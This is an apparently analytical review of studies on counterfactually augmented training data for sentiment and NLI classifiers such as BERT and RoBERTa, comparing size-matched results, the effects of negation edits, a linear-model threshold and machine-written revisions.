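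There is less evidence for models stronger than BERT. *NeuroCounterfactuals* used RoBERTa-base with the human-edited reviews, but its baseline without counterfactuals had only the original reviews, so it apparently did not control for the amount of data. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the human-edited reviews to evaluate a training method for such data, and its tests included Amazon and Yelp.

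One result suggests that stronger models have less to gain from revised training text. Kaushik and colleagues trained Longformer, a model for long texts based on RoBERTa, on a different collection of unrevised film reviews. It scored 93.4% on the revised reviews, close to the 95.1% that BERT reached after training with revisions. An SVM trained on the same collection as Longformer scored 46.1%. Longformer also scored 81.8% on Amazon, 80.3% on Twitter and 88.6% on Yelp, each within about three points of the augmented BERT. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Longformer's training reviews were different from BERT's and much longer.

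Training set size may matter too. For NLI, Joshi and He found that augmented data helped on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. The sentiment gains appeared with 3,400 reviews, so any similar limit for sentiment is probably higher.

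## 2021 to 2022: data size, pretraining and narrow edits as explanations

Joshi and He released their study in 2021 and presented the final version at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in May 2022. To explain why edited sentence pairs had improved NLI so little, they compared augmented SNLI with equal amounts of ordinary SNLI. They mostly used RoBERTa and tested out-of-domain accuracy on MNLI. They varied the amount of training data, the pretrained model and the range of edits, and each seemed to affect the result.

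### An early lead that doesn't last

With 1,400 training pairs, made up of 700 seeds and one revision of each, the augmented set gave higher accuracy on MNLI than ordinary SNLI did. Huang and colleagues had found no such advantage with 8,300 pairs. To test whether size explained the difference, Joshi and He trained on increasing amounts of augmented data and compared each set with an equal number of ordinary pairs. The augmented data gave higher accuracy only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, its accuracy levelled off and the ordinary data overtook it.

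The positive result at 1,400 pairs and the null result at 8,300 are therefore compatible. In the notation used for costs, a revision was worth more than a new pair in small training sets (*v* > 1) and less in larger ones. The ordinary set had caught up by the 2,000 mark, so adding ordinary data must have become more useful than adding augmented data before then. The fit isn't perfect, because the curve suggests that ordinary data should be ahead at 8,300 pairs, where Huang and colleagues found about a tie.

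Edited data did worse in a similar experiment with BoolQ. Joshi and He again used MultiRC questions as the out-of-domain test, and reported F1 scores because the answers were unbalanced. With about 1,000 training questions, edited and ordinary data did about equally well, but adding more edited questions lowered the score. The edited questions also did worse in the full-size comparison by Khashabi and colleagues.

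Joshi and He attribute both curves to the variety of the edits. As an ordinary training set grows, it covers more of the features that can decide a label, whereas editors may keep making the same few kinds of change. The experiment established the crossover, but this explanation is an inference, because more than size may have changed. The edited NLI collection has only 1,666 training seeds, so an augmented set of more than about 3,300 pairs must contain several revisions of some seeds. Seeds could have made up half of the set at 1,400 pairs but only a fifth of the full collection. Joshi and He don't say how they chose the additional pairs. The plateau could therefore come from repeated sentences, which also explain much of the low n-gram count in the full set.

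### BERT and RoBERTa

Joshi and He also compared two pretrained models. The table gives percentage accuracies on MNLI.

| Pretrained model | Augmented SNLI | Ordinary SNLI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.2 | 59.7 | +0.5 |
| RoBERTa | 70.0 | 73.8 | −3.8 |

They do not state the training size for this comparison. Their six edit types together contain 6,896 examples, so they may have used fewer than the 8,330 pairs in the full training set. The learning curve apparently also used RoBERTa, and it showed the augmented data doing better when training sets were small. The 3.8-point deficit here therefore suggests a training set well above 2,000 pairs.

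Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised accuracy by 14.1 points with ordinary data and by 9.8 with augmented data. Joshi and He suggest that a more heavily pretrained model can learn a rare but robust feature from the few ordinary examples that reveal it, so it has less need for edits that target it. They cite earlier evidence that larger pretrained models generalize better from such examples, but they didn't test whether this happened here. The BERT result is also too close to a tie to show that edits help weaker models.

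Joshi and He found a larger deficit with RoBERTa than Huang and colleagues, whose result was nearly a tie. The two teams drew different ordinary samples, and Joshi and He allowed up to 10 passes through the data where Huang and colleagues allowed 20. Joshi and He don't specify which size of RoBERTa they used, so it may also have been the larger version.

In a third comparison, from *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, BERT and RoBERTa instead did better on MNLI when trained with the human-edited pairs than with the same number of ordinary ones. Only a Bi-LSTM did worse. RoBERTa's average over the two halves of MNLI was 71.0% with the augmented data, close to the 70.0% in Joshi and He's experiment. If the training sets were similar in size, the two studies differ mostly in the ordinary baseline, which scored 73.8% in Joshi and He's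 experiment but must have scored below 71% in the later one.

Three size-matched comparisons with RoBERTa thus gave a tie, a loss and a gain for revised text. The tie deserves the most weight because it came from many training runs, whereas the later study reports one score per model with no measure of spread. Together, the results are better evidence that the difference on large sets is small than that revised text helps or hurts.

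The later study gives some support to the idea that pretraining reduces the benefit. Adding the revisions to the seeds raised BERT's MNLI average from 54.3% to 63.5%, but RoBERTa's only from 67.9% to 71.0%. These gains are over the seeds alone, though, and RoBERTa might also have gained less than BERT from additional ordinary data.

### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He illustrate the problem of narrow edits with a premise about a woman whose two children are eating pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can turn this hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the editor changes only the verb, the word "two" appears once under each label, just as "horror" appears in both the positive and negative versions of a film review. A classifier trained only on this pair could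 learn that the verb affects the label, but not that the number does.

To test this in practice, they trained RoBERTa on 1,400 pairs containing only one edit type and tested it on the others. A model trained only on insertions scored 79.3% on held-out insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary SNLI. But it did worse than the SNLI model on other kinds of edit, scoring 67.8% against 75.2% on word swaps and 55.0% against 69.3% on changes of negation.

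The size of these losses is uncertain. The negation test had only 80 examples, and when Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different subsamples of the training data, the loss on negation shrank from 14 points to 9 and the loss on word swaps from 7 to 4. Phrase replacements didn't fit the pattern. A model trained on them scored 77.1% on word swaps but 75.3% on other phrase replacements, where a model trained on ordinary SNLI scored 76.8%. Joshi and He attribute this to the breadth of the category, since replacing a phrase can change almost anything in a sentence.

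All these tests use edited SNLI pairs. For MNLI, Joshi and He kept the training set at 700 seeds and 700 revisions while they varied the number of edit types, starting with only insertions and adding one type at a time until all six were present. Accuracy on MNLI increased with the number of types, and with all six it was higher than after training on ordinary SNLI.

This is the most direct evidence for the narrow-edit explanation, because neither the size of the set nor the proportion of revisions changed. However, starting with insertions may have exaggerated the effect. On a test covering all edit types, models trained on insertions scored 66.0%, compared with 70.4% for word swaps and 70.8% for phrase replacements, so adding almost any other type might have helped. Adding the types in several different orders would have separated the effect of the number of types from the effect of each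 type's quality.

The experiment also doesn't explain the plateau above 2,000 pairs. Its 1,400-pair set already had all six edit types, so a larger set could not have been short of types. If narrow edits caused the plateau, the edits must have varied too little within types. This is possible because the types are crude. Joshi and He classified edits by rules about the form of the change, so replacing "swimming" with "running" counts as the same type as replacing "red" with "blue". Nobody in these experiments counted how many distinct robust features the editors had changed.

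On BoolQ, edits of one type transferred better. Training on edited questions alone did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He replaced 683 of BoolQ's 9,427 training questions with edited data of one type. When the edits were word swaps, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 77.4% on other word swaps, and from 61.0% to 70.8% on changes of number or quantifier. Part of this gain may come from familiarity with edited questions in general, because the baseline model had seen none.

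A similar mixture removed most of the harm for NLI. Joshi and He trained on 7,000 SNLI pairs, 10% of which were revisions of a single type. The model whose revisions were all insertions now matched the ordinary model on negation changes (both scored 77.3%) and did slightly better on word swaps (80.4% against 79.9%). Narrow edits therefore seem to do the most damage when they make up a large part of the training set. Adding a few hundred to a larger ordinary set looks safer, although Joshi and He report no MNLI scores for this mixture.

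### Why an unedited feature looks spurious

Joshi and He also put the argument into a linear model. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features that editors change (*x*ₑ), robust features that they leave alone (*x*ᵤ) and spurious features (*x*ₛ):

- *x*ₑ = *y*μₑ + noise
- *x*ᵤ = *y*μᵤ + noise
- *x*ₛ = *y*μₛ + noise

The longer the vector μ, the more strongly the feature correlates with the label. In a new domain, μₛ can change but μₑ and μᵤ stay the same.

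An ideal revision adds −2*y*μₑ to *x*ₑ, which moves it to where it would be for the opposite label, and leaves the other features unchanged. Since *x*ᵤ keeps its old value under a new label, its association with the label is reversed in the revisions and cancels the association in the seeds over the whole augmented set. The same happens to *x*ₛ. A linear regression then gives both features a weight of zero, because the data don't distinguish an unedited robust feature from a spurious one.

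Real editors don't all change the same feature. Suppose every seed has one revision and a share *q* of the revisions change a particular robust feature. In units of its original covariance with the label, the feature contributes 1 in the seeds. In the revisions it contributes *q* where editors changed it and −(1 − *q*) where they did not. The average over the full set is

(1 + *q* − (1 − *q*)) / 2 = *q*

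A feature keeps a fraction *q* of its covariance with the label, where *q* is the fraction of revisions in which editors change that feature. A feature changed in 2% of revisions, for example, keeps 2% of its covariance. A wider range of edits might therefore help, while more revisions from the same editors might not, because *q* would stay the same.

Joshi and He go on to ask when partial editing is worse than no editing. In their Proposition 1, the noise has unit variance and the squared lengths of the robust and spurious vectors are both 1. Let *t* be the edited share of the robust total, so that ‖μₑ‖² = *t* and ‖μᵤ‖² = 1 − *t*. Least squares gives these weights:

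| Model | Weight on *x*ₑ | Weight on *x*ᵤ | Weight on *x*ₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal robust model | μₑ/2 | μᵤ/2 | 0 |
| Trained on ordinary data | μₑ/3 | μᵤ/3 | μₛ/3 |
| Trained with partial edits | μₑ/(1 + *t*) | 0 | 0 |

The error is the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions, on test data where the spurious features have no relation to the label. It is 1/6 for the model trained on ordinary data. For partial edits, the paper's appendix gives

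1/2 + *t*/(1 + *t*) − *t*

which is greater than 1/6 whenever *t* is below about 0.767. But the derivation contains a mistake. It sets the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features in the test data to zero, although both depend on the label and are therefore correlated. With that covariance restored, the last term becomes 2*t*/(1 + *t*) instead of *t*, and the error is

1/2 − *t*/(1 + *t*) = (1 − *t*) / (2(1 + *t*))

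The corrected error equals the ordinary model's error of 1/6 at *t* = 0.5. Under the paper's assumptions, partial edits are therefore worse than no edits if they cover less than half of the robust signal. The printed formula puts this threshold at about three quarters. At *t* = 0.6, for example, the corrected error is 0.125, below the ordinary model's 0.167, while the printed formula gives 0.275.

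The qualitative conclusion still holds, and a separate analysis gives the same corrected threshold. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* uses a similar model but measures the angle between each classifier's weights and the ideal ones. For the case in Proposition 1, the cosine of that angle is √*t* with partial edits and 1/√2 with ordinary data, so the two are equal at *t* = 0.5. If the spurious vector has squared length *s* instead of 1, both methods give a threshold of *t* = 1/(1 + *s*). When the spurious feature is weak, such as *s* = 0.25, the edits have to cover more than 80% of the robust signal to outperform ordinary data, because removing a weak spurious feature helps less.

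The model assumes unlimited data, so it can't predict a crossover at 2,000 examples. Plausibly, a classifier with few ordinary examples can't learn the subtler robust features anyway, so it loses little if the edits hide them, whereas with more data it would have learned them. This explanation fits the learning curve, but Joshi and He did not measure which features their models had learned at each size.

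The later study calls the neglect of unedited features "myopia" and uses it to explain the difference between tasks. Sentiment may depend on relatively few robust features, so that light edits cover most of them, while NLI depends on many. Again, the study doesn't count the features in either task. It gives five selected examples from SST-2, a collection of short passages from film reviews, where RoBERTa trained on the augmented reviews made more mistakes on sentences with a complicated structure. One began "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained on original reviews labelled it positive with a probability of 0.99, while the augmented one labelled it negative with a probability of 0.52. Editors tend to change opinion words rather than sentence structure, so the mistake is consistent with myopia, but five selected examples cannot show that myopia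 caused it.

The linear model also assumes that editors leave spurious features untouched and know what the opposite label would look like. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) prove in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that edits can also fail when an editor assumes the most likely reading of a text, such as sincere rather than sarcastic praise, and so leaves out variants that a robust classifier needs.

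### How edits strengthened the negation shortcut

For negation, editors changed the spurious feature itself. Huang and colleagues had suspected this because their augmented models scored poorly on negation, and Joshi and He checked the labels. Contradiction was already the most common label among seed hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", and its share was even higher in the augmented data.

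Suppose, for example, that 100 seed hypotheses contain a negation word and 60 of them are contradictions. Editors turn 50 other hypotheses into contradictions by inserting "not", and turn 30 of the negated contradictions into entailments by deleting the negation word. The insertions add 50 negated contradictions, while the deletions add 30 entailments without a negation word. Contradictions now make up 110 of the 150 negated hypotheses, or 73% instead of 60%, even though every edit followed the instructions.

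Revised premises should counteract this because they pair the same negated hypothesis with other labels, but Joshi and He don't give separate counts for them. They classify only 200 of the 6,896 examples as changes of negation, but those could be a large share of the examples that contain a negation word.

They then compared models trained on equal amounts of augmented and ordinary data, using two tests. The first was the negation stress test, which adds "and false is not true". The second used MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word but does not contradict the premise. The table gives mean percentage accuracies, with standard deviations in brackets.

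| Training pairs | Negation stress test | Negated MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 57.5 (4.6) | 63.3 (3.8) |
| Augmented SNLI | 49.6 (1.5) | 55.7 (4.2) |

The stress test confirms the earlier result with a different set of training runs. The MNLI pairs add evidence from naturally written sentences, where an odd ending can't explain the errors. However, a model that overused the contradiction label in general would also do badly on a test without contradictions. Scores on MNLI pairs without negation words could have ruled this out.

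The label counts and the lower scores both fit amplification, which makes it the best available explanation. It is still partly an inference, because Joshi and He did not retrain without the negation edits, or with others added to balance the labels, to see whether the deficit disappeared.

The word-overlap explanation is supported by counts but not by a difference in accuracy. Among hypotheses that share more than 90% of their words with the premise, entailment was more common in the augmented data than in the seeds. This should make models more likely to infer entailment from shared words. HANS was again too hard to show whether it did, because both kinds of model scored below 10% on the half where shared words are misleading.

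Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a more general theory of when edits remove a word's association with a label. Suppose a share *p* of the examples containing a word have a positive label, and editors flip the label with probability *s* while leaving the word alone. In the edited examples, the positive share becomes

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

If editors flip the label half the time, this share is 0.5 for any value of *p*. If they always flip it, as in CAD, the share becomes 1 − *p*, so the labels balance only when the originals stay in the training set. The theory requires the choice of words to edit to be independent of whether the label flips, which is not true of negation.

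Gardner and colleagues checked the theory on expert edits of BoolQ questions and film reviews. For the typical word in the edited questions, the edit had flipped the label about 43% of the time, and almost no word was still detectably associated with an answer. Edits to the film reviews always flipped the label, and words in the edited reviews were associated with labels about as strongly as in the originals. They recommend that researchers monitor these figures while collecting edits. They counted words and labels but did not train a classifier on the edited texts, so their results support the account of how edits change a dataset but not a prediction about accuracy on MNLI.

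Joshi and He make two proposals based on their two main explanations, but they test neither. The first is to have language models rewrite different parts of a sentence, so that the edits cover more robust features, and to pay people only to label the results. The second is a training method that limits how heavily a classifier relies on the features that editors changed.

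## 2022 to 2026: human edits as a baseline in later studies

Researchers soon tried both of Joshi and He's proposals. Some had language models write the revisions, and others changed how classifiers learn from revisions. Several of these studies also trained a model on the human-edited reviews or sentence pairs as a baseline. Few people cite the papers for these scores, but the papers include size-matched tests with far more training runs than the original sentiment experiments had.

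### Sentiment: better on tweets, worse on Yelp

*NeuroCounterfactuals* has two comparisons with the human edits, both using RoBERTa-base and 30 runs per training set. The training data were single sentences from the film reviews. Each sentence contained a word closely tied to one of the labels, and it took the label of the review it came from. In one comparison, the researchers added all the revised sentences to the 8,173 ordinary ones, for a total of 16,679. In the other, they cut every augmented set to 8,173 sentences, of which apparently about 2,200 were revised.

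*PairCFR* used whole reviews and ten runs. One training set had the 1,707 original reviews and their revisions, and the other had the same total number of ordinary reviews. The table shows results for three of the models, BERT, RoBERTa and SBERT (a BERT variant designed to represent whole sentences). Each cell gives mean percentage accuracy after training on the ordinary reviews, then after training on the originals and revisions.

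| Test | RoBERTa, single sentences | BERT, whole reviews | RoBERTa, whole reviews | SBERT, whole reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.2 → 93.1 | 90.2 → 88.2 | 92.7 → 90.1 | 87.6 → 86.1 |
| Amazon | 90.4 → 91.9 | 86.4 → 86.4 | 87.1 → 88.5 | 80.7 → 83.9 |
| Twitter | 77.9 → 80.3 | 81.7 → 83.3 | 81.4 → 83.4 | 84.0 → 85.9 |
| Yelp | 94.7 → 94.5 | 91.0 → 89.9 | 94.0 → 92.2 | 89.7 → 87.9 |

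The augmented data raised accuracy on tweets by about 2 points in all four columns and lowered it on Yelp in all four. On Amazon, accuracy rose in three columns and tied in the fourth. With single sentences, the gains on Twitter and Amazon are more than five times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be noise between runs. With whole reviews, the Yelp losses are about three to six times their standard errors, and the Twitter gains for BERT and RoBERTa are less certain, at about two standard errors each.

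*PairCFR* suggests that Yelp is an exception because its text resembles the training data. This explanation would also fit the losses on the film reviews themselves. If some of the accidental patterns in film reviews also hold for restaurant reviews, a classifier that stops using them loses accuracy on both. Tweets have less in common with film reviews, so the classifier would lose less accuracy on them. The study doesn't test this explanation, and Kaushik and colleagues had found a small gain on Yelp with BERT.

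The whole-review results also help explain why BERT's original gains were larger. When trained on about the same number of ordinary reviews, BERT scored 6 to 9 points higher on each of the three tests in *PairCFR* than in the 2020 follow-up. With augmented data, its scores rose by only 0.5 to 3.3 points. Some of the change may come from the test sets, which are not identical, but the pattern is what one would expect if the earlier ordinary baselines were poorly trained.

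The single-sentence baseline is easier to beat than the whole-review one. Its sentences apparently all came from the same 1,707 reviews as the revised ones, so it added no independent reviews. In both studies, the spread comes from changing the random seed, so it may leave out the effect of drawing a different ordinary sample.

Doubling the training set made little difference. With all 16,679 sentences, the gain over ordinary data was 1.6 points on Amazon and 3.3 on Twitter, compared with 1.5 and 2.4 at equal size. The loss on Yelp grew from 0.2 to 0.8 points. So most of RoBERTa's gain in this experiment can't be due to having more sentences.

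### A few revisions in a large training set

A practitioner with a large labelled collection would more likely add the revisions to it. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) did this with DeBERTa-base, another successor to BERT, adding either the 1,700 human revisions or 1,700 ordinary Amazon film reviews to the full IMDb training set of about 25,000 reviews. The tweets come from the Sentiment140 collection, and SST-2 contains short passages from film reviews. Accuracies are percentages.

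| Training data | Tweets | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 75.3 | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| IMDb and 1,700 human revisions | 75.8 | 91.3 | 88.2 |
| IMDb and 1,700 Amazon film reviews | 69.7 | 84.5 | 73.2 |

At equal size, the human revisions are ahead by 6 points on tweets, 7 on Yelp and 15 on SST-2. Dixit and colleagues see this as evidence that counterfactual data helps more than additional ordinary data. But the Amazon reviews made the classifier much worse than adding nothing. It is hard to see why 7% more film reviews should lower accuracy on other film reviews by 11 points, unless something was wrong with their labels or format. Dixit and colleagues report variation of less than half a point across runs, so a single bad run seems unlikely to explain the drop.

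The comparison with IMDb alone is more informative. It isn't strictly matched, but 7% more data should hardly matter by itself. Against it, the revisions added 0.5 points on tweets and 1.3 on Yelp. The largest gain, 3.6 points, was on SST-2, which differs from IMDb mainly in length. The Yelp gain contrasts with the losses in the smaller training sets. The revisions made up only about 6% of the data here, so training penalized the classifier less for relying on patterns that also work on Yelp.

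### NLI: another tie on MNLI and the same trouble with negation

*PairCFR* repeated the NLI comparison with seven runs per model. The augmented set was the full human-edited collection of 8,330 pairs, and the baseline had the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. As before, each cell gives accuracy with ordinary data, then with augmented data. The MNLI row averages the matched and mismatched halves.

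| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 78.9 → 73.5 | 85.2 → 80.9 | 77.0 → 71.6 |
| MNLI | 58.4 → 59.7 | 70.8 → 70.6 | 54.9 → 57.3 |
| Negation | 41.0 → 35.4 | 52.5 → 45.8 | 45.2 → 35.1 |
| Word overlap | 50.8 → 54.7 | 61.8 → 64.8 | 48.3 → 54.9 |
| Spelling errors | 53.6 → 54.0 | 67.4 → 67.4 | 51.2 → 53.3 |

For RoBERTa on MNLI, the difference is 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.65. This agrees with the near tie Huang and colleagues found and makes the 3.8-point deficit in Joshi and He's experiment look unusual. There are now four size-matched comparisons of RoBERTa on MNLI, and the two with the most runs are both ties.

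The augmented data produced a small gain for SBERT, which had the lowest baseline, a smaller one for BERT and none for RoBERTa. Joshi and He's pretraining explanation predicts this order, and the order supports it better than their own result for BERT, which was half a point. But the BERT and SBERT gains are only about two standard errors, and three models are weak evidence of a trend. The sentiment results don't show the same order, since RoBERTa gained at least as much as BERT on Amazon and Twitter.

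Accuracy on SNLI drops by 4 to 5.5 points, about as much as BERT's did in the original experiment. For RoBERTa, this drop narrows the gap between SNLI and MNLI accuracy, but accuracy on MNLI does not improve.

All three models scored 5.5 to 10 points lower on the negation test after training on the augmented data. BERT and SBERT scored about 35%, close to chance. After the same training, all three scored higher on the word-overlap test, which adds a similar ending without a "not". This strongly supports the view that the revisions reinforce the link between negation and contradiction.

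The word-overlap result is harder to reconcile with Joshi and He's label counts, which suggested that the revisions should make models rely more on shared words. But the test is a weak check on this. It adds the same phrase to every hypothesis, so it measures distraction as much as reliance on overlap, and the scores with ordinary data varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 4.5 to 6.7 points.

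### Making the loss use the unedited words

*PairCFR* mainly aimed to fix the narrow focus that Joshi and He had described. Its argument uses a small classifier with two features, one that the editor changes (*r*) and one that the editor leaves alone (*u*). Since *u* is the same in an example and its revision, its weight does not help separate them, and ordinary training on the pair mainly adjusts the weight on *r*.

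The proposed remedy is a contrastive loss, which acts on the network's internal representations of the texts. For each example, it is low when texts with the same label have similar representations and texts with other labels have different ones. If *s*⁺ is the similarity to a text with the same label and the *s*⁻ are the similarities to all texts in the batch with other labels, the loss is

−log [ *e*^(*s*⁺/τ) / ( *e*^(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ *e*^(*s*⁻/τ) ) ]

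averaged over the texts with the same label. The constant τ controls how hard the training pushes on the closest texts. The texts with other labels include the example's own revision, which differs only in the edited words, but also unrelated examples that differ in everything else. To tell those apart, the network can use *u* as well as *r*. Training minimizes a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary one, and each batch contains originals together with their revisions.

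The table shows RoBERTa's average accuracy on four sentiment tests (Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and SST-2) and five NLI tests (the two halves of MNLI and the three stress tests). The second and third rows show results for existing contrastive methods that need no human edits. One makes extra copies of a text by translating it into another language and back, and the other selects ordinary examples that are difficult for the model.

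| Training data and loss | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, ordinary loss | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary data with back-translations, contrastive loss | 89.3 | 65.9 |
| Ordinary data, contrastive loss with difficult examples | 89.5 | 65.4 |
| Human edits in random order, ordinary loss | 87.6 | 63.8 |
| Human edits paired in batches, ordinary loss | 87.8 | 66.0 |
| Human edits paired in batches, contrastive loss | 89.9 | 66.8 |

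The full method did best on both tasks. But contrastive training on ordinary reviews came within 0.4 points of it on sentiment, so most of that gain doesn't require human edits. The full method's lead was larger with BERT, at 1.2 points on sentiment and about 3 on NLI. The methods use different contrastive losses, so these leads show only roughly how much the edits themselves add.

In the fifth row, putting each original in the same batch as its revisions had a surprisingly large effect on NLI. It changes only the order in which RoBERTa sees the data, yet it raised accuracy on the negation test from 45.8% to 54.4%, slightly above the score with ordinary data. None of BERT, SBERT or T5, a pretrained model that treats every task as text generation, gained as much as a point on negation from pairing alone, so the RoBERTa result doesn't show that shuffling is a general cause of the negation problem.

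Another experiment trained T5 with the contrastive loss on one, two, three or four revisions per seed. Accuracy on the matched half of MNLI rose from 65.2% to 71.0%, which the study attributes to more diverse revisions. But the training set also grew from 3,300 pairs to 8,300, which explains the gain equally well. Either way, T5's accuracy didn't level off at around 2,000 pairs as RoBERTa's had in Joshi and He's experiment.

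T5 trained with all four revisions also beat a version trained on 20,000 ordinary pairs, by an average of 3.3 points over the five NLI tests. Nearly all of that gain comes from the word-overlap test, where the augmented model led by 14 points. It led by only 1.5 and 0.2 points on the two halves of MNLI. The result is still good for data efficiency, since the ordinary set was more than twice as large, though anyone with SNLI already has the ordinary data.

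### Machine-written revisions

Tongshuang Wu and colleagues introduced Polyjuice in 2021 as one response to the cost of human editing. *AutoCAD* (2022) describes it as a GPT-2 language model trained on pairs of original and edited texts, and users can specify a type of change, such as negation or deletion. Its edits don't target a particular label, so people still have to label the output. For this reason, Dixit and colleagues left it out of their comparison, and *NeuroCounterfactuals* used its output only as test data. On those machine-edited film sentences, training on the human revisions raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.5% with training sets of equal size. At least some of the benefit on edited text therefore extends to machine edits.

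Labelling revisions costs less than writing them, and Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) reduced the human labelling too. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, they trained a second classifier to label Polyjuice's revisions by comparing each one with its original. With people labelling only 10% of the revisions, they report 14% to 21% fewer errors on IMDb, Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, about the same benefit as when people labelled them all. The originals came from SST-2, so the study doesn't test the crowdworkers' film-review edits.

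Later generators aim for a specific label. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to rewrite phrases in NLI premises and a strong NLI model to discard revisions that didn't seem to change the label. It also removed revisions that relied on common negation words or repeated too much of the hypothesis. This is close to the guided editing that Huang and colleagues had suggested, with a filter instead of an expert. Models trained on the resulting 75,000 pairs were more accurate than models trained without them, by about 6 points on stress tests and 2 points out of domain.

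Chen and colleagues also checked the human-edited SNLI pairs. Three new annotators labelled each revised pair without seeing the original, and their majority label matched the editor's intended label only 83% of the time. The figure was 73% when the editor had tried to turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. People also disagree about ordinary NLI pairs, so these figures alone don't show that revised pairs are noisier, but labelling errors could be another reason why a revised pair helps no more than a new example.

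However, wrong labels seem to do less harm than one might expect. Dixit and colleagues had GPT-3 revise the same 1,700 film reviews, using phrases that a search program had found in other reviews. In a manual check, 41% of the revisions had the wrong label. DeBERTa still scored 78.1% on tweets when trained with these revisions, compared with 75.8% when trained with the human ones. It also did better on Yelp reviews, but the program had searched Yelp for phrases, so Yelp was no longer an entirely new domain.

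Fewer than half of 50 machine-written examples checked in *NeuroCounterfactuals* had clearly switched sentiment, counting ungrammatical ones as failures. In training sets of equal size, the machine-written sentences still matched the human edits on Amazon and did slightly better on Yelp, though they were about 1.5 points behind on Twitter. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefit comes from isolating exactly what decides the label. Part of the benefit could come from a wider range of text or from noise in the training data. Kaushik and colleagues had already seen BERT improve when they replaced a few words at random. But the relation to the original text does seem to matter, because out-of-domain accuracy fell when the *NeuroCounterfactuals* program no longer had to keep the original's main concepts.

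*CREST* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a classifier that also marks the words it bases its decision on. Adding a small number of valid machine-written revisions to the training data made the classifier more robust, sometimes more than human revisions did.

De Raedt, Bitew and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification under Distribution Shift*, trained three multilingual models on English film reviews and tested them on Amazon reviews, tweets and restaurant reviews in 13 languages. Adding the human revisions of the English reviews improved accuracy in the other languages. Two cheaper methods based on large language models did about as well or up to 3.1% better on the Amazon and restaurant reviews. Their summary of the study doesn't compare the revisions with an equal number of ordinary reviews, so the improvement may partly reflect a larger training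 set.

### Larger language models

All the size-matched tests of the human edits used models that are small by current standards. *PairCFR*, whose largest model has about 250 million parameters, lists larger models as a next step. I know of no size-matched test from 2025 or 2026 of a current large language model on the human-edited IMDb or SNLI data, although one may well exist.

The closest recent result comes from other data. In *MACRO* (May 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 on two sentence-classification tasks in seven languages. One task is to identify the topic of a sentence, and the other is to identify the theme of a Bible verse. The researchers then added counterfactuals that Gemma had written. These edits changed Gemma's own prediction, which is not always the same as changing the correct label. The table gives accuracy averaged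 over the languages.

| Training | Topics | Bible verses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary examples | 92.5 | 76.9 |
| With counterfactuals from simple prompting | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| With counterfactuals from the new method | 93.1 | 77.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement, and the simpler counterfactuals made the model slightly worse despite adding data. Scores for individual languages change in steps of about 0.5 points on topics and 0.9 on Bible verses, which implies roughly 200 and 110 test sentences per language. The new method's average gain is therefore only about one sentence per language on topics and less than half a sentence on Bible verses.

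The tests used the same kind of text as the training data, and counterfactual data has rarely helped even small models on such text. A large model could still benefit on text from other domains. The experiment also had no size-matched baseline, but the extra examples should have been an advantage, so the lower scores are stronger evidence against the counterfactual data.

### Human-edit results by type of comparison

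The table shows the 2022 to 2024 results for models trained on the human edits. Changes are in percentage points relative to training on ordinary data. The last column gives the number of runs and the range of standard deviations on the listed tests, excluding negation.

| Comparison | Study and model | Ordinary set | Augmented set | Change out of domain | Runs and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
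| Size-matched | *NeuroCounterfactuals*, RoBERTa | 8,173 sentences | 8,173 sentences | Amazon +1.5, Twitter +2.4, Yelp −0.2 | 30 runs, 0.7–1.7 |
| Size-matched | *PairCFR*, BERT | 3,414 reviews | 3,414 reviews | Amazon 0.0, Twitter +1.6, Yelp −1.1 | 10 runs, 0.3–2.7 |
| Size-matched | *PairCFR*, RoBERTa | 3,414 reviews | 3,414 reviews | Amazon +1.4, Twitter +2.0, Yelp −1.8 | 10 runs, 0.6–2.8 |
| Size-matched | *PairCFR*, SBERT | 3,414 reviews | 3,414 reviews | Amazon +3.3, Twitter +2.0, Yelp −1.9 | 10 runs, 0.4–1.1 |
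| Size-matched, doubtful baseline | Dixit and colleagues, DeBERTa | IMDb and 1,700 Amazon film reviews | IMDb and 1,700 revisions | Tweets +6.1, Yelp +6.8 | Variation under 0.5 |
| Size-matched | *PairCFR*, BERT | 8,330 NLI pairs | 8,330 NLI pairs | MNLI +1.3, negation −5.5 | 7 runs, 0.8–1.6 |
| Size-matched | *PairCFR*, RoBERTa | 8,330 NLI pairs | 8,330 NLI pairs | MNLI −0.2, negation −6.7 | 7 runs, 0.8–1.6 |
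| Size-matched | *PairCFR*, SBERT | 8,330 NLI pairs | 8,330 NLI pairs | MNLI +2.4, negation −10.2 | 7 runs, 1.6–2.2 |
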